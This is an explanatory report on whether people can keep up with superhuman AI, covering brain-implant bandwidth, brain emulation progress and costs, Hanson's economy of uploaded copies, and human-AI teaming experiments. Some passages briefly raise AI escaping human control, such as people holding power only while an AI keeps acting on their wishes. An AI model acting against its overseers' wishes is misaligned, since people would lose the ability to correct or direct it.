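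Words per minute are easier to compare. One BrainGate user typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink users have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the company's target for speech is 140. An earlier implant that decoded attempted speech reached 62, according to Stanford's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. The last column of the table converts these speeds into bits, assuming five characters a word and one bit per character. A character of English carries about one bit because readers can often guess it from the text before it.

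| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best users | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Advanced typist with a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation, Neuralink's target | 140 | 12 |
| Reading at an ordinary speed | 240 | 20 |

A person can score high on cursor control and still write slowly. Choosing one of 32 keys takes 5 bits, so a user who sustained 11.32 bits a second on an on-screen keyboard would type about 27 words a minute.

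The implant company Paradromics (2026) has published much higher rates, averaging 202 and 230 bits a second in two sheep. Its electrodes recorded from the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and the rates measure how much information the recordings contained about sounds the sheep heard. This shows that the hardware can carry data at these rates, but the sheep weren't choosing what to send.

Musk thought Neuralink might reach a megabit per second by the middle of 2029. To do that, its cursor record would have to double about every two months from now on.

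### Who has them

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when US regulators allowed it to begin a larger trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) stresses that the regulators approved only the trial, and that the implant remains experimental. The participants have paralysis or have lost their speech. Musk says the company should treat such people first because they have the most to gain from a risky device, though he would like them to communicate faster than healthy people do.

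For these users, implants already reduce a large inequality. Arbaugh has returned to school to study neuroscience, and a medical student named Sebastian uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, including to study for exams. Casey Harrell, who can no longer speak clearly because of ALS, used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he rated 79% of his 180,000 decoded sentences as correct or mostly correct. A healthy person would find that error rate intolerable and would communicate no faster, so today's implants make people more equal by helping those who have lost an ability.

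### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. They count only information that changes the outcome of a task, so for a typist copying a manuscript, they count which keys she presses but not how hard. Tasks as different as typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube give roughly this rate. The senses take in about a hundred million times as much.

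If this estimate is right, a healthy person can already use their hands and voice to convey nearly everything they have to send. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) reports that Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink device with a huge number of channels may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

*What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Even the higher figure is less than 1/25,000 of a megabit a second.

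Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains their view that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Paradromics illustrates how much information movement can involve with 14 groups of joints. If each can take 10 positions and changes ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. The true figure would be lower because the joints tend to move together, but it could still be well above 10 bits a second.

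An implant might use this unconscious capacity to control a robotic arm more smoothly, or perhaps several arms at once. That wouldn't help the engineer follow an AI system's reasoning, because doing so takes deliberate thought. Even Paradromics, which promotes faster implants, concludes that Zheng and Meister's figures undermine the hope of transcending human limits through a better connection.

Jiang also suggests that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that never gets out, since all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. He leaves the question open but gives two reasons for doubt: brains evolved to control bodies at roughly their present speed, and the same low rate appears in tasks that use very different senses and muscles. Meister told Scientific American that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, and that nobody knows why. In the same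 article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests that neural engineering may be unable to get around the limit.

Even if a decoder could read much more of the brain, most of what it picked up would not be anything the person meant to say. Someone about to answer a question may consider several words and reject all but one. Jiang therefore separates the signals a device can decode from the statements a person is willing to confirm as their own. Prediction can reduce the number of choices a user makes, but the user still has to decide whether the prediction is right. As devices read more, this confirmation takes up a growing share of the work.

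### One slow step in a fast system

A faster link saves only the time people spend waiting for information to pass through it. Suppose the engineer and her AI system have a project that takes 100 hours, with the steps done one at a time. The AI system works for 90 of those hours, and she spends the other 10 deciding what to do and checking the results. The table shows what happens as the AI system gets faster while her speed stays the same.

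| Speed of the AI system | Its hours | Her hours | Total | Gain for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Thorstad described the same bottleneck in AI research. Here, a person is the part that doesn't speed up. Once the AI system is 100 times faster, the person accounts for 92% of the project's time.

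Suppose she spends 2 of her 10 hours typing instructions and waiting for replies. A perfect implant would eliminate those 2 hours and raise her maximum speedup from 10 times to 12.5 times. If another enhancement also doubled her thinking speed, her remaining 8 hours would become 4, and the maximum would be 25 times. A rival who let an AI system do all the work at 1,000 times the original speed would finish in six minutes, about 40 times faster than she could. She could still win if her decisions were better than the AI system's, but superhuman AI would by definition nearly always make better ones.

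The shorter delays Buterin describes would save little time in work of this kind. If she exchanged messages with the system 200 times a day and an implant made each exchange two seconds faster, she would save less than seven minutes a day. Shorter delays would matter more in tasks that require constant small corrections, such as steering a vehicle.

She could also speed up the pair by making fewer decisions. If she handed over nine tenths of her work, the project would take just over an hour, but the AI system would then be doing 99% of the original work. Neuralink has already tried a simple version of this. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes a participant who thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an AI agent then carries out on his computer. The company presented this as an early example of what a faster brain-machine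 link could offer. But the participant needs only a few words to start the agent, and a healthy person could say them aloud.

Musk's partial answer is that people might supply the purpose and leave the thinking to AI. He compares this to the brain, where he says the planning regions mostly serve older regions that produce desires. The slow human step would then matter less, because people would only need to choose goals. But stating a goal takes very little bandwidth, so this weakens the case for a megabit link. People would also remain less able than the AI system, and they would have power only as long as it kept acting on their wishes.

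Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a simple model of the problem. He assumes that a person consents to a decision only if the crucial steps take place in their own brain. The brain must also handle any information it exchanges with the machine, so a larger machine can't raise the number of such decisions above a fixed ceiling. If AI ability grows exponentially, it eventually passes any ceiling. Kitamura suggests adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise the ceiling but might change who the person is. His conclusion depends on the assumption about consent. The model sets no ceiling for people willing to let the machine decide, but they would no longer be making the decisions themselves.

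### Horses and cars

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that enhancement could let people keep up. It compares an enhanced person to a horse fitted with machinery in 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. It argues that engineers could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but only long after they had built the racing car, even if they had started on the horse twenty years earlier.

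They also point out that screens already deliver information to the brain quickly and that the visual system is good at absorbing text. To beat reading, an implant would have to write knowledge in the brain's own format and connect it properly to everything the person already knows. Scientists are still far from understanding that format, and if they succeeded, AI developers might use the discovery first. A person who learned to control ten computers at once by thought would face AI systems that controlled a million computers ten thousand times faster.

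The horse analogy assumes that people have to compete with machines unaided. People own the machines and can use them, which is roughly what a person with an AI assistant does. But the ability then comes from the AI, and if the person can't direct it, a brain implant that gives them a better connection to it doesn't help.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the early estimates for embryo selection, thinks the available enhancements might keep people competitive for "a few weeks or months" at most. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he argues that AI would keep improving rapidly while the brain stayed much the same, until the combination was essentially an AI system. He thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought, not the connection between brain and computer. He also doubts that implants could greatly improve an adult's intelligence, because many of the differences between people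 arise while the brain is developing.

METR's figures give a rough idea of how much AI progress an implant could offset. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, an implant that doubled the length of the tasks a person can handle would offset 3.6 months of progress. A tenfold improvement, far beyond anything an implant has achieved, would offset about a year.

Shulman, Yudkowsky and Soares all see some use for enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares want more intelligent people to help find a way out of the danger while governments stop AI development. Shulman thinks enhancement would be most useful for making better decisions early on, such as how to make the first advanced systems safe. He suggests that implants might let American and Chinese leaders verify that they were being honest with each other about an AI treaty. But he sees little sense in giving an advanced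 AI system access to people's brains if they don't trust it, and he thinks a system that was trying to help them would understand them perfectly well when they spoke.

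## Uploading: what has been built and what economic models predict

An upload, unlike a person with an implant, could think faster by running on faster hardware. Whether this would let anyone keep up with superhuman AI depends on when uploads arrive, how much they cost to run, and who can pay for them.

### Three tasks

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write that emulating a brain would require engineers to map its wiring, measure its activity, and run a model of it. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

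To map a brain's wiring, a laboratory preserves the dead brain with chemicals, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photographs each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. It doesn't show how strongly a neuron responds to a signal or how quickly it recovers after firing, so researchers also have to record neurons at work in living brains. They then write equations for each neuron, choose values that fit the recordings, and run the whole network on a computer, ideally with a real or simulated body attached.

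Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either contain the memory or report that it had none.

### From worms to people

The table gives their figures for four species. The GPU counts for the mouse and the human come from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and assume the simplest kind of model neuron. GPUs are the chips that run most AI systems.

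| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Most neurons recorded at once | about 150 | tens of thousands | about 1 million | hundreds |
| Share of the brain imaged finely enough to map | all | all | 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Image data for a whole brain, in terabytes | 4 to 12 | 80 | 1 million | 2 to 2.8 billion |
| GPUs needed for a simple model | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |

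Efforts to emulate small animals are held back by missing data about their neurons, not by a lack of computing power. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, enough for six worms. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated one faithfully. The animal twists so much as it crawls that the best recordings capture only about half its neurons. One group stimulated worm neurons individually and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

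This is a bigger problem for people. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain, so engineers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. Some evidence from mice suggests they could. In one region of the mouse brain, the size of a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, reliably predicts the strength of the connection.

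Brain mapping has become much cheaper, falling from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 per neuron in recent work on fish larvae. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting the tracing errors in a mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a whole mouse map could take five years and $100 million. He bases this on gels that swell brain tissue until ordinary microscopes can resolve its synapses, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI software that checks the tracing. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a complete emulation project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and is possible within the decade.

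*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion. It suggests that a swelling method combined with faster optics could lower this to $4 billion, but nobody has yet made that combination work. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so Schons's mouse estimate, scaled up by volume, would come to $240 billion. The $4 billion figure therefore depends on very large savings from automation.

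In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The group guessed the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. Existing machines can therefore handle a network of this size, but the simulation did not reproduce any particular person's mind.

Forecasts in this field have gone badly wrong before. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes a 2009 lecture in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. Fifteen years later, the most significant recent model from his Blue Brain Project covered 4.2 million rat neurons.

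### The fruit fly in a simulated body

The most successful model based on a complete wiring map is of a fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024. It has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when its charge passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of their connection, and the chemical a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

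That left one number to adjust, the strength of a single synapse. Shiu and colleagues set it so that stimulating the sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model then got 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, right. But the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemicals that alter a fly's state over minutes or hours. Schons adds that the virtual fly doesn't fly, learn, socialise or sing.

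In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

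Eon's new contribution was the link between brain and body, since the brain model was two years old and the body came from NeuroMechFly, a simulator built in Switzerland. The Decoder pointed out that Eon had released code for the brain but not for the link. An early version of NeuroMechFly had already learned to walk like a real fly with a simple controller and no wiring map, so without the missing code, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the emulated brain. Eon also hasn't shown the fly learning anything, and Schons considers changes in wiring through experience essential to any real emulation.

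*Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the newest map, which is larger and covers a male fly's complete central nervous system of about 166,700 neurons. The Janelia research campus released it with help from Google, and within days programmers had shared demonstrations of it playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies" and found that most of the demonstrations with published code did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The programmer who made the Beat Saber demonstration said it worked on only one song and made little use of what the fly saw.

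### Whether uploads or superhuman AI would come first

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that computers would become as powerful as brains before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence. Engineers could then copy a mind without understanding it, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. In a later talk about his book *The Age of Em*, he supported this with an informal survey of AI researchers who had spent at least 20 years in their field. They typically thought the field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in that time. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries.

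AI has since progressed far faster than that. The LessWrong memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which leaves little time for uploads to arrive first. Schons thinks his current readers could live to see a human brain running on a computer, but in the next few decades rather than the next few years.

Superhuman AI could speed up the work by designing experiments and correcting the wiring map, but it couldn't do much to shorten the physical steps. Preserving and staining a brain takes several weeks, and neurons grown in a dish for testing take months to mature. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. Because the scan destroys the brain, engineers would want to test everything on mice first. The memo's author thinks the whole process would take at least about six months, and more realistically over a year. At its current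 rate, METR's time horizon for AI systems would grow about tenfold in a year, so the first uploads would start well behind the AI that helped make them.

Chalmers would prefer the opposite order. In *The Singularity*, he argues that an AI system made by emulating or enhancing a human brain would probably begin with human values. He concedes that these values are flawed, but in ways people understand well. He also warns that good initial values may not survive repeated redesign.

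His argument depends partly on whose brain is uploaded first, since many people would misuse unchecked power. The memo's author doubts that uploads would be clearly more trustworthy than AI systems and thinks they would be a poor starting point for building superintelligence. Schons began studying emulation hoping it would make AI safer, but is now less sure it would help because AI is advancing so fast. Developing human-based minds first would probably require governments to hold back other kinds of AI for decades.

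### Whether an upload could keep pace

The memo estimates that an upload running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs, mostly for their memory. Recording the state of a human brain's synapses takes 3 to 5 petabytes, and each GPU holds 80 gigabytes. Three petabytes would fill 37,500 GPUs, so the lower end of the range seems to assume that much of the data can be compressed. Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs falls within the same range but is for much simpler neurons.

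The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If each upload needed 20,000 H100s, all of them together could run 2,000 uploads. With 1% of the chips, only 20 uploads could run, in a world of more than 8 billion people. At first, only governments, companies and a few very rich people would have access to integration with machines.

An upload could run faster than a brain if someone paid for faster hardware. The Fudan simulation was at least 65 times slower than a brain. Such simulations spend much of their time moving data, which limits how much faster processors will help. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold.

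Copying and backup would give an upload large advantages over biological people. A trained upload could have a thousand equally trained copies the next day, and it could be restarted from the previous night's backup after a fatal accident. Neither advantage would help it catch up with AI systems, which can already be copied and backed up.

The upload would also keep the design of the brain. Better chips help both AI systems and uploads, but AI developers also replace the software. Training efficiency is estimated to improve 2.5-fold to sixfold each year. If the efficiency of running the systems improved as quickly, AI would become about 100 times more efficient relative to an unmodified upload in five years at the lower rate, and nearly 8,000 times at the higher one. Both figures assume the trend continues, which it may not.

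The first uploads might not be able to learn. The two models that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs leave out the lasting changes in synapses through which a brain forms memories. Such an upload could hold a conversation but not remember it the next day. The memo describes the rules for these changes as the least certain part of the project. If engineers got these rules slightly wrong, the upload might resemble someone who had taken a psychiatric drug for years, recognisably the same person but with different moods and a different way of learning.

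To keep pace, an upload would therefore have to change its own design. This would still be hard because, as Yudkowsky points out, the human brain is undocumented and was never built for upgrades. But an upload could experiment in ways a biological person can't. It could make a copy, alter it, watch it for a month and return to the backup if the change went badly. This might raise its rate of improvement, k in the growth equation, and not just its starting level. However, each failed experiment might be a person who suffered or went mad. AI systems can also test changes on copies of themselves, and their designs are easier to change.

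### Uploads that edit themselves

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread, proposes that uploads who could edit themselves would soon choose to become something else. Competition makes this plausible. If two uploads want the same job and one accepts a modification that doubles her output, the other has a strong reason to do the same. If each edit replaced 1% of an upload's mind, only about 5% of the original would remain after 300 edits, even if she had approved every one.

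A person may survive such a large change. A woman of 50 may share few beliefs or abilities with the child she was at 5, but nobody concludes that the child died. Whether an upload survives depends largely on what the edits change. If she gained a better memory for numbers, she would still be pursuing her own plans for her own reasons. But if AI software replaced most of her reasoning and motives and left only her name and childhood memories, it would be hard to claim that she had kept pace.

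Uploading can keep a person equal to AI only if she survives it. If it kills her and creates someone else with her memories, that successor becomes AI's equal and she does not. Society might still value such successors, and might be better off with them in charge than with machines. But anyone who refused to upload for fear of dying would have to keep up with both machines and uploads.

### Whether the person survives

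Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person. He is fairly confident that it would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices replacing a person's neurons one at a time. Because each device behaves exactly like the neuron it replaces, the person acts normally throughout and keeps saying that they are conscious.

If an upload made by replacing neurons one at a time isn't conscious, then consciousness must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. It would be strange for it to vanish completely when a single neuron was replaced. If it faded gradually, there would be a stage at which someone had lost, say, all colour from their experience but sincerely believed that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain. Someone who thinks consciousness depends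 on living tissue can reject this, but has to accept that people could be badly wrong about their own experience.

He is less sure about identity. If Dave's brain survives the copying, it is natural to think that the biological Dave is still Dave and that his copy, DigiDave, is someone else. It is then hard to see how destroying the original brain could turn an identical copy into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, which would be the upload if the brain were gone. Many people find this hard to accept, because whether someone survives would then depend on what happened to another body.

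Survival is easier to believe in if the brain is replaced gradually. If engineers replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month, there would be no obvious month in which he died, and Chalmers would be happy to upload in this way. But he thinks the first feasible method may well be destructive, and according to the LessWrong memo, there are fundamental physical barriers to scanning a living brain in enough detail. Destructive uploading therefore looks the most achievable, but it also leaves the most doubt about whether the person survives.

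The argument from gradual replacement also gives little support to uploads that edit themselves, because it assumes that each new part behaves exactly like the old one, and edits are meant to change how the mind behaves.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson leaves these questions aside and considers what would happen if uploads could do human jobs. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for a computer to run a copy of her, and the copy would repay the loan from its wages. The copy would start without her possessions, her job or her husband. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living.

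She, or someone like her, can keep accepting such offers as long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum a copy would accept. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. Because each upload can become thousands of workers, a few willing ones are enough to lower the wage until it barely covers the hardware, the energy and whatever else the most willing upload demands. By then, a large share of contract lawyers could be copies of one person.

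This lower limit is now far above human wages. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, an upload that needs 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour. That price would have to fall by a factor of 400 before an upload could compete with a lawyer who earns $100 an hour, and by another factor of ten to compete with someone who earns $10. If computing costs halved every two years, uploads could compete with the lawyer in about 17 years and with the lower-paid worker nearly seven years later.

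A slight difference in ability between two uploads could lead to a very large difference in how many copies are made of each. If one upload drafts contracts 1% better than another at the same price, employers have little reason to copy the second. The first people to upload also have a head start in experience and reputation if scanning someone costs much more than copying an existing upload. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, leaving out many people who were just as well qualified. He argued that this would be worse if uploading arrived later, because cheaper hardware would let the first uploads run faster and copy themselves more.

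Speed would also be for sale. An upload running ten times as fast as a biological person would get ten years of experience in one year. Hanson expected the extra speed to be of limited use at first, while most colleagues and machines still worked at human speed, and then to spread as fast uploads formed their own communities. He thought strong social hierarchies might develop, with some uploads like gods compared with others.

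Hanson's *The Age of Em* extends the model to a whole society. Employers train one upload and copy it a million times, and the world economy may double every few weeks. Biological people lose most of their jobs but could still become very rich if they owned part of the economy. If investments doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. A person with no savings would gain nothing from this growth and would have no wage.

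Hanson argued in 1994 that total wealth should rise enough to make almost everyone better off, as long as people held shares in the firms that lent to uploads. He admitted that many people might not diversify in time, and that governments had often failed to compensate people who lost out from other changes. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, which would lose its value first.

### One lawyer who can afford a copy

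Suppose Ruth and Sam are equally good lawyers who each earn $200,000 a year and spend $100,000. Getting scanned and running a first copy costs $1 million, and each further copy costs $300,000. Ruth starts with $1 million and Sam with nothing. Each copy earns a lawyer's wage, costs $50,000 a year to run and puts the rest towards more copies, while Ruth lives on her own salary.

If wages stay at $200,000, each copy earns $150,000 a year after expenses, and the number of copies grows by half every year. After ten years Ruth has about 58 copies. By then Sam has saved $1 million and buys his first copy. Both groups then grow at the same percentage rate, so Ruth's group stays about 58 times as large as Sam's as long as these conditions hold.

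Now suppose other lawyers make copies too, and wages fall by 10% a year. The table ignores wear on the hardware and any change in its price.

| Year | Lawyer's wage | Ruth's copies | Sam's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 1 | $0 |
| 5 | $118,000 | 5 | $319,000 |
| 10 | $70,000 | 10 | $303,000 |

Ruth does less well than before, but Sam never manages to make a copy at all. His savings reach about $343,000 in the seventh year, and then his wage no longer covers his expenses. In the tenth year he earns about $70,000, while Ruth's copies together earn about $200,000 after costs, on top of her own salary. The two have the same ability, and the whole difference comes from Ruth having $1 million at the right time.

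A loan could prevent this. If Sam borrowed $1 million at 5% interest in the first year and repaid it at the end of the tenth, he would owe about $1.6 million and have ten copies on hardware worth about $3 million. Equal access to credit would therefore help him more than a later fall in the price of scanning. But if everyone borrowed, wages would fall faster and some borrowers would be unable to repay.

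The example also assumes that Ruth's copies willingly put their earnings into a common fund. They might not, because each remembers earning that first million and might rather spend money on a holiday than on making another copy.

### Copies acting as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He calls these groups superorganisms. According to Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala's summary of the paper, most of the superorganisms' advantages come from the ease of duplicating uploads and preserving the ones with useful traits.

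Suppose a group trains 100 copies of an engineer in 100 different ways and finds which one does the best work. If the other 99 agree to be deleted, the group can replace them with copies of the best one and have 100 excellent engineers on the same hardware. A firm whose workers refuse to be deleted would have to keep paying the other 99 or retrain them, and would lose contracts to the group.

Such a group would have more power than the same number of separate people. An employer can usually find someone who will break a strike, and a government can split a movement by offering some of its members a deal. Neither tactic would work well against a thousand copies who trusted one another completely. Shulman warns that superorganisms could override human values, but also thinks their internal coordination could help solve global problems that require many parties to keep an agreement.

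Copies of the same person would not necessarily be loyal to one another. Two copies of a selfish man, for example, would both want the same house. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and he thought someone with a million copies would try hard to be different from them. Copies would also become less alike as their experiences differed. A group could limit this by regularly replacing its members with fresh copies of one trusted original, though it would lose whatever the replaced members had learned. Only uploads who accept being replaced this way could form a superorganism, but if those groups prospered, copying would soon make such uploads common.

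### Objections to the model

Hanson doesn't present his scenario as a firm prediction. In an interview about the book, he puts the chance of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand (Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*). The economist Bryan Caplan was willing to assume that the technology would work, but he argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's reasoning from that assumption wasn't rigorous enough.

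One doubtful assumption is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* questions whether they could measure what each neuron does, record how the neurons are connected, and get a working person by running the result. Four decades after the worm's wiring was mapped, nobody has produced a faithful copy of it, which supports this doubt. If engineers had to understand the brain first, they might be able to improve it soon after they could copy it. The period Hanson describes, in which uploads are ordinary human minds, could then be very short. He accepted that his forecasts would stop applying once people could substantially redesign minds.

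The wage argument also leaves out much of what makes workers valuable. Clients may want a lawyer who knows their business, and a thousand copies of one person are likely to share the same blind spots. Hanson acknowledged that a lack of variety could be a disadvantage in creative work. These factors would protect some jobs, but probably too few to support most of the population.

The most important assumption is that human minds would still be worth copying. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that uploads are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. If an AI system can draft a contract for less than the cost of running an upload, no lender will finance the copy, and Ruth's $1 million buys her nothing she can sell. Wages would still fall towards the cost of hardware, in this case the hardware that runs the AI system. Hanson recommended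 preparing for either case by owning something other than the ability to work.

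## People working with AI: experiments and workplace data

Mind uploads don't exist yet, but very many people already work with AI assistants. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of software developers reported using AI every day. Researchers can therefore measure whether a person still adds anything to a strong AI, and which people gain the most from using one.

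Philosophers disagree about whether this help counts as enhancement. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, use "enhancement" only for changes to how a person functions, and the broader term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance. A calculator counts only as augmentation, because it gives its user the right answer to a long multiplication by doing the reasoning for them, without changing their mathematical ability. The distinction matters when someone loses access to the tool.

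### Chess teams

Chess players tested teams of humans and machines long before AI could write. In freestyle chess, a player may use any computer program during the game, and a person playing with a program is called a centaur. The eight largest freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs outperformed both the best human players and the best programs playing alone.

According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person ran several programs and decided which to follow when their advice conflicted. They usually contributed this judgment rather than chess skill, so a player much weaker than every program could still improve the team if they knew when each program tended to go wrong.

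Freestyle teams had a real but not overwhelming advantage over computers alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a program released in 2013, to judge 850 samples of play by freestyle teams and 849 by computers alone from the same years. When the samples were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, the teams took 85 of the top 100 places. The teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers', partly because the computer samples included a set of matches with long thinking times. When the comparison included programs from the next five years, the teams still led on matching moves but had no clear advantage on errors.

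Programs then became so strong that it no longer made sense for people to choose between them. Choosing became useful again when programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero came to work on quite different principles, but as Marginal Revolution points out, another program now makes the choice. People have therefore lost the job of supervising chess programs as well as the job of playing. They may keep the supervising job longer in other fields, where results can take longer to arrive. A chess game ends in a clear result within hours, but a company may wait years to learn whether an AI system gave it good advice about a merger, so a program has much less to learn from.

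### When the pair does worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner did better alone.

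When the person was better than the AI to begin with, the pair beat both of them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, people did different tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. They identified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right only 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing. With help they reached 69%, still below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every answer the AI gave.

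If the person's mistakes on the reviews were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the time. The pairs fell far short of that because someone had to decide which answer to accept, and in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person decided. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when it is wrong.

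As an AI improves, a person checking its work can also go from helping to harming the results, even if she checks as well as before. Suppose a reviewer of an AI's yes-or-no answers catches 60% of its errors but also overrules 5% of its correct answers. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers as the AI becomes more accurate.

| AI alone, correct | Errors she fixes | Correct answers she spoils | Pair, correct |
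|---|---|---|---|
| 7,300 | 1,620 | 365 | 8,555 |
| 9,000 | 600 | 450 | 9,150 |
| 9,500 | 300 | 475 | 9,325 |
| 9,900 | 60 | 495 | 9,465 |

She stops being useful once the AI is right about 92% of the time. To remain useful at 99%, she would have to overrule fewer than 0.6% of its correct answers. A cognitive enhancement could keep her useful for longer by improving her judgement.

The experiments in the 2024 study mostly used older kinds of AI, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options. On those tasks, the pairs scored 0.27 lower than the better partner. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs gained 0.19, though the sample was too small to rule out no effect. This left open whether language models would make better partners.

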